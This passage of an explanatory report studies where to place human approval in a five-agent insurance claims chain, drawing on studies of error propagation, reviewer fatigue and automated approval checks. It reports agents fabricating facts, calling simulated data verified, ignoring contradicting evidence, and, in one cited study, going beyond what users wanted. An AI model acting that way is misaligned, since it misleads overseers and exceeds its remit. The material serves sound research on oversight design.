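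Other problems would remain. C and D would already have finished, and the letter would already present the claim as valid. A refusal also does not correct anything. OpenAI's kit returns the refusal to the model, with an explanation if the developer supplies one, and the model may try again with a smaller amount. The insurer should write code that ends the run after a refusal and sends the claim to a person.

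A gateway for outside tools also cannot inspect the finding that B passes to C, because the insurer's orchestrator hands it over in its own code. In OpenAI's kit, one agent can call another as if it were a tool, and a developer can require approval for that call. An orchestrator that already works this way could hold a claim before it reaches C almost as easily as before the payment, but the insurer's engineers would first have to rebuild theirs to do so.

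The insurer should therefore put the first checkpoint just before the payment, with a link to the original form on the approval screen, and close the other routes to the payment system at the same time. A checkpoint between B and C becomes worth the extra effort if handlers keep rejecting finished claims for errors they could have seen after B, or if an earlier agent starts to have side effects of its own.

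### Retrofits by cost

The costs in the table are relative and reflect how many parts of the insurer's system would have to change. Only the first row also includes the handlers' time.

| Retrofit | Engineering cost | What it prevents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove E and have handlers make the payments | Lowest, but with the most manual work | Payments that no person has made | Removing the agents' right to pay, and enough staff |
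| Automatic limit at the gateway | Low | Payments above a set amount, without human judgement | A gateway on every route to the payment system |
| Human approval at the payment tool or gateway | Moderate | Payments that nobody approved, and visible errors in the amount or account | Saved state, request keys, callers that can wait, a rule for silence, fresh credentials and separate accounts for the agents |
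| The same approval, with the original documents | Moderate | Also errors that a handler can find by comparing the claim with the form | Documents stored under the claim number, and a screen that shows them |
| Pause between B and C, when they run in order | High | Wrong findings on coverage, before C and D build on them | A separate step for the pause, a route back to B, a form for corrections and new tests of C |
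| Pauses in parallel branches | Higher | Errors in either branch, before D combines the results | All of the above, with rules for partial answers and for cancelling the other branch |
| Pause inside another firm's agent | Depends on the firm | Errors in the firm's work, before it sends the estimate | The firm's agreement, access to its evidence and a compatible way to pause |

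## Controlled experiments: how errors travel from one agent to the next

The insurer can hold each claim just before E pays it, or earlier, between B and C. The better place depends on where errors start, whether later agents repair them, and how many errors a handler can still find at each point. A short calculation gives a first answer, and researchers have tested some of its assumptions by planting errors in chains of agents and tracking what happens to the errors.

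### Five agents that are each right 95% of the time

Suppose each of the five agents gets its own step right on 95% of claims, errors are independent, and no agent repairs an earlier agent's error. A claim then comes out right only if all five steps are right:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

About 77% of claims come out right, and about 450 of the day's 2,000 claims go wrong.

If a handler is added after C, 0.95³, or 85.7%, of the claims she receives are right and 14.3% are wrong. If she repairs every error, all claims are right when they reach D, and errors by D and E reduce the share to 0.95², or 90%. If she repairs 60% of the errors, the share of claims that are right when they reach D is 0.857 + 0.6 × 0.143 = 0.943. After D and E, it is 0.943 × 0.903 = 0.851, or 85%.

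| Where the handler sits | Claims that come out right if she repairs every error so far | If she repairs 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| No handler | 77% | 77% |
| After A | 81% | 80% |
| After B | 86% | 82% |
| After C | 90% | 85% |
| After D | 95% | 88% |

On these assumptions a later checkpoint is always better, because the handler can repair the errors of more agents. But the table also assumes that she finds the same share of errors at every checkpoint. After D she is reading a finished letter and may find a smaller share. A handler who repairs 60% of errors after C would have to repair about 44% after D to do equally well.

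Real errors are seldom independent. If all five agents run on the same model, one badly written form may cause several of them to make mistakes. In a chain where every agent has a different job, this overlap raises the share of claims that come out right. If all five failed on exactly the same claims, that share would be 95% instead of 77%. Shared errors are harmful when one agent is supposed to check another, since a checking agent built on A's model may also read the 3 as an 8. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents that split up a task work on different parts of it. Extra agents therefore add no redundancy, and every part has to be right.

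Repairs by later agents also change the result. If B, C, D and E each corrected 20% of the errors they inherited, 84% of claims would be correct without any handler, almost as many as with the handler after C who repairs 60%. The insurer cannot tell how much a checkpoint would add until it knows how often its agents already correct inherited errors.

### Planting an error and following it

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error, keeping everything else fixed. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six arrangements of agents that included a fixed sequence, a debate and a hierarchy.

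Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when the error reached only one agent, probably because the others still had a correct version to work from. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, yet its multi-agent systems lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the error.

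In the burst-pipe claim, A's error reaches every agent that could have contradicted it, because B to E have only A's version of the date. This makes the case less mild than it looks, even though only A misreads the form. If B also received the original form, it would have a second chance to notice the 3, and the insurer would not need a handler for that check.

Errors can also spread through repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In fixed sequences, the share rose in steps as the error moved from one agent to the next. The paper's model calculates the chance that an agent avoids the error by multiplying its chances of resisting each neighbour's version. If an agent has a 30% chance of adopting an error from one neighbour, a second neighbour repeating it raises the chance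 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Repetition matters more among peers that all write to one another than in the insurer's chain, where each agent receives messages from only one other.

### Faults at the handoff

Even when an agent does its work correctly, the message that reaches the next agent can be wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, intercepted messages between agents and withheld, delayed, shortened or altered them. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum browsing, programming and office work.

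One of its three arrangements resembles the insurer's chain. A planner passes a task to a worker, the worker passes evidence to a verifier, and a fourth agent decides. When a fault affected one of its messages, this sequence failed about 97% of the tasks it had completed without a fault. A second arrangement, called "Flat", added a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent and failed between 37% and 62% of such tasks, depending on the model.

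The flat layout had an advantage by design because its second route carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault. The comparison shows the value of an undamaged copy more than the value of a particular layout. This also explains an apparent conflict with earlier experiments on faulty agents, which, according to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, found hierarchical oversight more robust than flat discussion between peers. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the hierarchy did no better than the sequence because its supervisor had no other source of the worker's evidence.

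The position of the fault also mattered, but neither early nor late faults were always worse. In the website administration tasks, the worker looked things up repeatedly, so it could recover from a lost observation by looking again. Of 110 such runs with the DeepSeek model, a later copy of the data arrived in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the fault instead removed the evidence on its way to the verifier, every matched run in the sequence and the hierarchy failed, because no agent consulted the website again after that point.

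Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the chain carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. Of the failures with complete records, 21% were silent. The share was 76% when part of a message was missing, 26% when its content was altered, and zero when the final handoff was missing. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence had not arrived. Some of the study's failures are therefore correct answers that lacked the required evidence, which an insurer might consider less serious than a wrong payment.

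A program that checks for required fields could catch the incomplete messages. Altered content is closer to the misread date, and its effect varied widely between tasks. In the Flat arrangement, it caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of programming runs, so this study's figures can't replace a test on insurance claims.

A human checkpoint also delays a message, often by hours. When Zhou and colleagues made messages miss their deadline, 73% of runs failed. Their agents had not been set up to wait for a person, but the result supports the engineers' warning that callers and deadlines must change before a pause is added.

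Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test programs. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. The agents also take different paths on different runs of the same task, so part of the 59 seconds may be ordinary variation unrelated to the delay. The study doesn't show whether wrong content spreads.

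### Failed runs, traced back to the first error

The best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Experts annotated 150 traces to build it and agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team released another 1,600 traces. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises the main result as showing that misalignment between agents and missing verification predominate.

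MAST labels what went wrong in a run, which may be far from where the error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the original error in 95 failed runs from two public collections, one of them MAST's. In 44 of them, a verification step approved something wrong. The underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. An organisation needs to know which of these errors occurred, as well as that verification failed, to decide what a new checkpoint should show the reviewer.

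In the typical run, the first error came 18% of the way through, and its effect became visible after another two-thirds of the run. If the insurer's agents all took the same number of steps, the 18% mark would fall within A's work. In one of the two collections, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. Wang and colleagues placed the error's origin before that step in 37 of 88 runs, often because a plan or list of facts already contained the mistake.

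The agents could usually have noticed the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting it before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

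Both collections contain only failed runs, so they leave out any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and then succeeded. Seven in 68 is therefore not the rate at which agents repair errors. Zhou and colleagues, who recorded successes too, found that 10% of runs still succeeded after a planted fault had visibly affected the agents, but that figure includes both real repairs and faults that turned out not to matter.

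An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but the response did not fully remove the error in any of them. Typically, the orchestrator changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, and the same problem returned. Similarly, a handler who only refuses a payment would leave the wrong date in the chain.

Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no person checked a sample for agreement. One of the study's findings does not depend on that annotation. A text search showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the collection lists an agent other than the orchestrator as the source of the failure. A checkpoint after the last agent should therefore confirm that an agent actually finished the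 work.

### How far different arrangements amplify errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

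Its best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures use the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes the agents make. The last column below directly compares failure rates, calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Average success | Amplification in the trace | Failure rate compared with one agent |
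|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents whose outputs a program joins | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator with subagents that also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of failure rates between about 1.1 and 1.3. The differences are modest on either calculation. They also found no significant effect of trace-level amplification on performance when their statistical model controlled for other features of the arrangements.

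The independent agents never pass work to one another, so their result cannot show an error moving down a chain. None of the four arrangements is a fixed sequence like the insurer's. The nearest evidence comes from planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. On these tasks, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one example, three agents split a job that needed only one. The first looked up a recipe that was available instantly, the second checked an inventory that all of them could see, and the third made the object.

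The study offers some support for checks between agents. Arrangements in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The orchestrator was best at keeping agents from leaving out facts established earlier. Software performed all of these checks. The checks used part of a fixed budget, which may be why fewer factual errors did not raise the overall success rate.

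### The six failure types in the Gradient Institute's report

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list six ways in which a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them. They derived the list for risk analysis, not from a single experiment, and some of the failures have more experimental support than others. The examples from the claims chain are invented.

| Failure type | Example in the claims chain | Support from these experiments |
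|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A's wrong date leads B, C and D astray | Direct: Yu and colleagues and *From Spark to Fire* planted errors and followed them |
| Communication failures between agents | B finds that the policy covers the damage "if the pipe was indoors", and the condition gets lost on the way to C | Direct: Zhou and colleagues damaged messages at the handoff |
| Monoculture collapse, when similar models share a weakness | A and a checking agent both read the 3 as an 8 | Indirect: Yu and colleagues gave all agents the same error, but did not compare shared with different models |
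| Conformity bias, when agents reinforce each other's errors | D accepts a doubtful amount because B and C raised no objection | Indirect: Wang and colleagues found agents that acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on |
| Deficient theory of mind, or wrong assumptions about what other agents know | B assumes that A has already compared the date with the plumber's invoice | None, although Cognition reported the problem in its own product |
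| Mixed motives | C aims for low estimates and D for few complaints, and together they delay claims | None, since the agents in each experiment worked on a common task |

The last two types may be just as common and harmful, but experimenters can remove a message more easily than they can plant a wrong assumption, and the effect is easier to measure.

### Where in a chain a check helps most

Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They removed one agent's role instructions, which lowered the whole system's accuracy, and then allowed one repair. They compared four ways of choosing which agent to repair: a random pick, the last agent in the chain, the agent whose output had changed most, and a method that first subtracts the damage each agent inherited.

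The method subtracts from each agent's decline the part it inherited from the agent before it. Suppose the quality of A's output falls by 30 points and B's by 25, and earlier measurements show that B normally passes on 80% of any decline in A. A's decline then accounts for 24 of B's 25 points, leaving 1 unexplained. All 30 of A's points are unexplained, so A needs the repair. With this method, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%, and the other three methods recovered less. In a separate test, it found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for the method that looks for the largest change.

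The system failed two-thirds of its questions even when undamaged, and the repair involved restoring a prompt, not consulting a person. The insurer could still use the procedure by running claims with known correct results through the chain, damaging one step at a time and measuring how far the damage spreads. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

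Wang and colleagues used Claude to judge which controls would have addressed the errors in their 95 failed runs. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed 74%, a precise task description fixed at the start 67%, and human review only 33%. Human review was never the most direct control. These figures are judgements from old traces, because nobody ran the systems again with the controls in place. A control also counted only if the material it inspects would have revealed the error, so a human reviewer who could read the same evidence as the independent judge might do much better than 33%.

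These results support the insurer's plan to put its first checkpoint just before the payment, provided that the handler sees the original form. A check at that point can catch errors from more agents, and the form gives her a source that A has not altered. The results also support cheaper changes, such as sending the form to B or having a program reject incomplete messages. But no person took part in these experiments as a reviewer, and none of the experiments added a control to a system already in use. They can help the insurer decide where a check is worth having, but they don't show what adding one would cost.

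### Results that newer models may have changed

The finding most likely to last is that agents need access to undamaged information, because even a very capable model cannot use evidence that never reaches it. Zhou and colleagues recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs by replacing one model with another, and 19% to 27% by changing the arrangement to Flat. Their three models were fairly small, however, and a leading model might more often notice missing information and request it.

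The behaviors that Wang and colleagues recorded are more likely to have changed. Both of their collections date from 2025, and newer models may invent fewer facts and ignore less of the evidence they are given. The crashes caused by the content filter resulted from one system's setup, so they are weak evidence about other systems.

Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If so, better models have already removed the reason for some chains of agents. The rule held in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task set, but its statistical basis is weaker than the paper suggests. Under the stricter of the paper's tests, the clearest remaining effect is that several agents also do well on tasks where one agent does well. That does not show that adding agents stops being useful.

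With better models, the insurer's checkpoint would prevent fewer wrong results. If each agent were right 99% of the time, 95% of claims would come out right without a checkpoint and 98% with a perfect handler after C. She would prevent about 58 wrong results a day, compared with about 257 when each agent is right 95% of the time. Her work would become more monotonous, because only about one claim in 34 would reach her with an error, instead of one in seven.

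## Studies of reviewers: what a person at a checkpoint can catch

The calculation for the claims chain assumed a handler who repairs either every error or 60% of them, but people can catch far fewer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The insurer cannot replace 60% with 13.6%, because the testers were approving computer commands rather than insurance claims. But studies of reviewers show some of the conditions under which people miss errors, and the insurer can check whether its new checkpoint would create those conditions.

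### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, which helps explain why the answers fall into stages.

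| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Changed settings, listed forbidden actions, wrote standing instructions for a project | They felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and some never changed the default settings |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small tasks | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed, or how to put a complex aim into prose |
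| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs, or noticed that a run was taking unusually long | The agent's stated reasons could be confident and wrong, and a correction in mid-run often failed |
| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for fixes | They had to understand code they had not written, and to review it all again after each fix |

Most participants never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because participants gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

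Participants talked most about later review and had developed four shortcuts for it. They took the agent's plan as a fair account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they couldn't judge Go code well.

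The insurer's handler could easily take the same shortcuts, reading D's letter instead of the claim and treating B's finding that the policy covers the damage like a passed test. However, the interviews record only what developers said about their own habits, and nobody counted the errors they missed by taking these shortcuts.

Another participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their reports agreed. Agreement is more reassuring if the agents fail for different reasons. If each is right 95% of the time, both are wrong on one task in 400 when their errors are independent, but on one in 20 when they fail on the same tasks, in which case agreement adds nothing. A handler who sees that B, C and D all accepted a claim has even less reason to feel reassured, because all three worked from A's date. This remark is the closest the interviews come to covering the review of several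 agents' work, and Anthropic's experiment did not compare one agent with several.

### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. Such requests tend to lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accept 93% of requests. Anthropic published a figure of 97% in August 2026.

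A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. To judge a reviewer, we need to know how many of the requests were bad. If each of the insurer's agents is right 95% of the time, about 371 of the day's 2,000 claims contain an error when they reach the checkpoint before E. A handler who approved 97% of the claims would refuse 60, so even if every refusal were correct, she would catch only about 16% of the claims with errors.

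Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. That may be right, but people can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, and a vague request probably produces more unsuitable plans than unsuitable commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that, as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to stepping in when something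 goes wrong.

The data fit that reading, but they don't show whether the interruptions came in time. There may also be more to interrupt when an agent has more freedom. Stepping in works better for code, which a developer can usually restore, than for a payment that E completes in seconds.

The same analysis includes nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. Claude classified the calls from their contents alone, so it could not detect approval steps elsewhere in a customer's software.

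Reviewers of finished code also become more approving. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes submitted by agents to public software projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approvals of changes written by people did not rise in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

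Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This is the weak point in their argument, because they counted comments rather than measuring inspection directly, and a careful reader has less to comment on when the code is better. All the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality.

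The change was also modest. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of the same data, notes that the average shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift that small may not show up in simple statistics on the wording of comments, half of which are 11 words or shorter.

### Automation bias

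Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer despite available evidence against it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect a reviewer who is rested and handling a first case.

Psychologists studied people's reliance on automated aids long before language models. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues ran a flight-simulator experiment in which some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them of a problem. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post that gives the results second-hand, reports that people with the aid missed 41% of these problems, while people without it missed 3%. In the claims chain, B is supposed to refer doubtful claims to a person. If handlers come to rely on B to do this, they may take the absence of a referral as evidence that the burst-pipe claim is sound.

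Anthropic's experiment is closer to an approval checkpoint. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

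Several features of the experiment may have made people seem worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved a dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random in the sequence of requests. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences in who reached the later requests rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product, which now replaces most approval requests with an automated check.

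Still, the dangerous text was on the screen, and 910 people approved it. The insurer's error is harder to see. A handler who spends three minutes on each claim reaches her fiftieth after two and a half hours. She has more time to think than someone glancing at a command, but she may need most of it to find the form and compare the dates.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires.

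Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer's workload leads her to rely on quick judgements. She has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee consequences, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes her more likely to agree with it. Because she no longer does the work herself, she then loses the skill to tell good work from bad. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. Better automation gives its operator less practice, which leaves her less prepared for the rare cases when she has to intervene.

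Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge could not have had in mind, because developers can now use approvals as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to read, training could reward confident summaries over accurate ones, and the next version would be harder to oversee. They present this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed in a deployed system.

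The paper's evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from people who used automation to do a task, rather than people who approved an agent's work. It cites a study at several medical centres on whether endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI during colonoscopies, but the study is observational and cannot rule out other causes. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Its evidence on coding agents relies partly on developers' own accounts, including the Microsoft interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. The claim that people lose skills they stop using is plausible and has support. Supporting the stronger claim that reviewing itself causes the loss would require a study that tests reviewers over time.

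Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users changed how they supervised agents. This gives some support to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but nobody has shown that these users caught more errors as a result. Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

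Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools might solve the problem, but point out that a clearer screen does not help someone who has been approving requests for six hours. A wrong explanation on that screen can also make matters worse if the reviewer trusts it.

Automation can also keep new reviewers from learning the skill. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres where AI agents handle the simple cases and pass the exceptions to people. Junior staff then never get the practice they need to handle the exceptions. This is an opinion without data, but the insurer can test it against its own records by counting how many handlers have decided a water-damage claim themselves in the past year.

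### The staff that 2,000 claims need

Reviewing 2,000 claims a day at three minutes each takes 100 hours, which would require 12.5 handlers if each can review for eight hours a day. Three minutes may not be enough to open the original form and compare it with the agents' findings, so the table also includes figures for a five-minute review.

| Claims reviewed | Minutes per claim | Hours a day | Full-time handlers on duty each day |
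|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 12.5 |
| All 2,000 | 5 | 167 | 20.8 |
| The riskiest 10% | 3 | 10 | 1.25 |
| The riskiest 10% | 5 | 16.7 | 2.1 |

These numbers are minimums. The chain runs seven days a week and most handlers work five, so keeping 12.5 people on duty requires employing 17.5, before allowing for holidays, illness or breaks. With only four handlers on duty, they would have 58 seconds for each claim.

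Having enough hours in total is still not sufficient, because claims wait. Suppose one handler can review 20 claims an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, claims arrive at random, some take longer than others, and she takes them in order. The average time from a claim's arrival to her decision is then:

time in hours = 1 / (20 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Average time per claim |
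|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 60 minutes |
| 19.5 | 2 hours |
| 20 or more | The queue keeps growing |

An increase from 18 to 19 claims an hour adds less than 6% to her work but doubles the delay, because it halves her spare capacity from two claims an hour to one. A manager who sees a handler idle for 10% of her shift may want to give her more to do, but the delay would then grow much faster than the savings.

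A team that shares one queue copes better. If the chain sends all its claims to handlers around the clock, about 83 arrive each hour, and five handlers can review 100. Under the same assumptions, a claim takes about five minutes on average, including the three minutes of review. But if one of the five is ill, the other four can review only 80 an hour, and the backlog grows by more than three claims an hour, or about 27 over an eight-hour shift.

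### Why a late checkpoint has less room

An insurer that plans for human approval from the start can hire enough handlers and promise customers a decision within a day. This insurer set its budget and promises for a chain that pays within minutes. When it adds a checkpoint, it has to take handlers off other work, and each claim they hold breaks a deadline that someone else is responsible for meeting.

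The easiest ways to clear the backlog all weaken the review. Handlers can spend less time on each claim, approve when in doubt, or let claims through once a deadline has passed. This looks like an improvement in the insurer's reports because the queue gets shorter and customers stop complaining. Refusals take longer to explain and leave someone with more work. Dan Leiva, a consultant whom TechTarget interviewed, argues that a reviewer needs the authority to stop a decision without a penalty. Measuring handlers by claims per hour creates such a penalty, because checking a claim again lowers their rate.

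In *Habituation at the Gate*, code reviewers' approvals and waiting times rose together, which would fit this account. But neither Yu and colleagues nor Anthropic compared reviewers who joined an existing process with reviewers who had been part of it from the beginning, so the case against late checkpoints is an inference from staffing and deadlines. The insurer should still change the deadline before it switches the checkpoint on, because otherwise the handlers will meet the old deadline by reading less. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that developers should treat the reviewer's needs as constraints on the design instead of adding them afterwards.

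### Ways to make the review work

The most obvious remedy is to review fewer claims. If handlers see only the riskiest 10%, the work falls from 100 hours a day to 10. TechTarget describes a version of this at Cognizant, where one agent can check another's work and refer a particular transaction to a person. The article gives no figures on the errors that get through.

The result then depends on how the insurer measures risk. A score based on the amount, the customer's history and the agents' confidence would probably rate the burst-pipe claim as safe. If the riskiest 10% of claims contain 40% of the errors, the score does four times better than chance but still leaves 60% of the errors unreviewed. The insurer can estimate how many errors it is missing by also reviewing a random sample of the other 1,800 claims. Reviewing fifty of them a day would take two and a half hours. If 5% of the unreviewed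 claims were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong claim on 92% of days. The sample would itself prevent few wrong payments, but it would show the insurer when the score had stopped working.

Better displays can help with the claims that people see. For the burst-pipe claim, the handler needs the handwritten date more than she needs a longer explanation from B. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. The insurer could show her only the form, have her type in the incident date, and use software to compare it with A's. If she types 3 March, the mismatch stops the payment, even if she would have missed it in D's letter.

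This remedy has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users may like such systems less. Handlers who are already behind will probably like them least, because typing the date adds time to every claim.

Batch review means showing related decisions together instead of one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work before review, so that the reviewer can judge the related actions as a whole. The higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is at best indirect support for this, because people review a plan before the work is done and a batch afterward. For the insurer, a screen showing 50 incident dates beside images of the handwritten dates could reveal that A often confuses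 3 and 8, which is hard to see one claim at a time. The screen should still require a decision on each claim, because if one click approved all 50, a moment of inattention would affect 50 payments.

AI assistance has the strongest quantitative evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Having the testers review the commands it allowed would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. They might have caught more than six if they had seen only a few doubtful commands, but the experiment did not test this.

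The check performed less well on real cases. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which its agents had gone beyond what a user wanted, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of routine actions. The company said the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and it still recommends that people review major changes to production systems.

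Unlike a dangerous command, a misread date can't be recognized from its text alone. To catch the error on the burst-pipe claim, a checking model would have to read the form again without sharing A's weaknesses. The insurer could test several models on old claims whose correct dates it knows, and choose one that makes mistakes on different forms than A does. That model could then refer claims to the handlers when its date differs from A's, so that they spend their time on claims with a discrepancy to resolve.

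Whichever remedies the insurer chooses, it can measure what its handlers catch by planting errors among the real claims. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method, which airports use to test baggage screeners. Planting ten false dates a day for 20 days would give 200 results, enough to estimate the share that handlers catch to within about seven percentage points. The payment system would have to block payment of the planted claims. The insurer should tell staff that the tests exist, because they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and should respond to a missed date with a break or a change of task before resorting to a reprimand.

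## Records of late changes: what happened when controls were added after release

The insurer expects adding a checkpoint late to cost more than planning one from the start. Software engineers have believed something similar about changes in general since 1976, when Barry Boehm published figures on the cost of correcting errors. In the best-known version of the claim, correcting a mistake late in a large project costs about 100 times as much as correcting it at the beginning.

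### The old claim and its test

The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. If a developer changes one sentence in the requirements after the program is written, the team may have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions.

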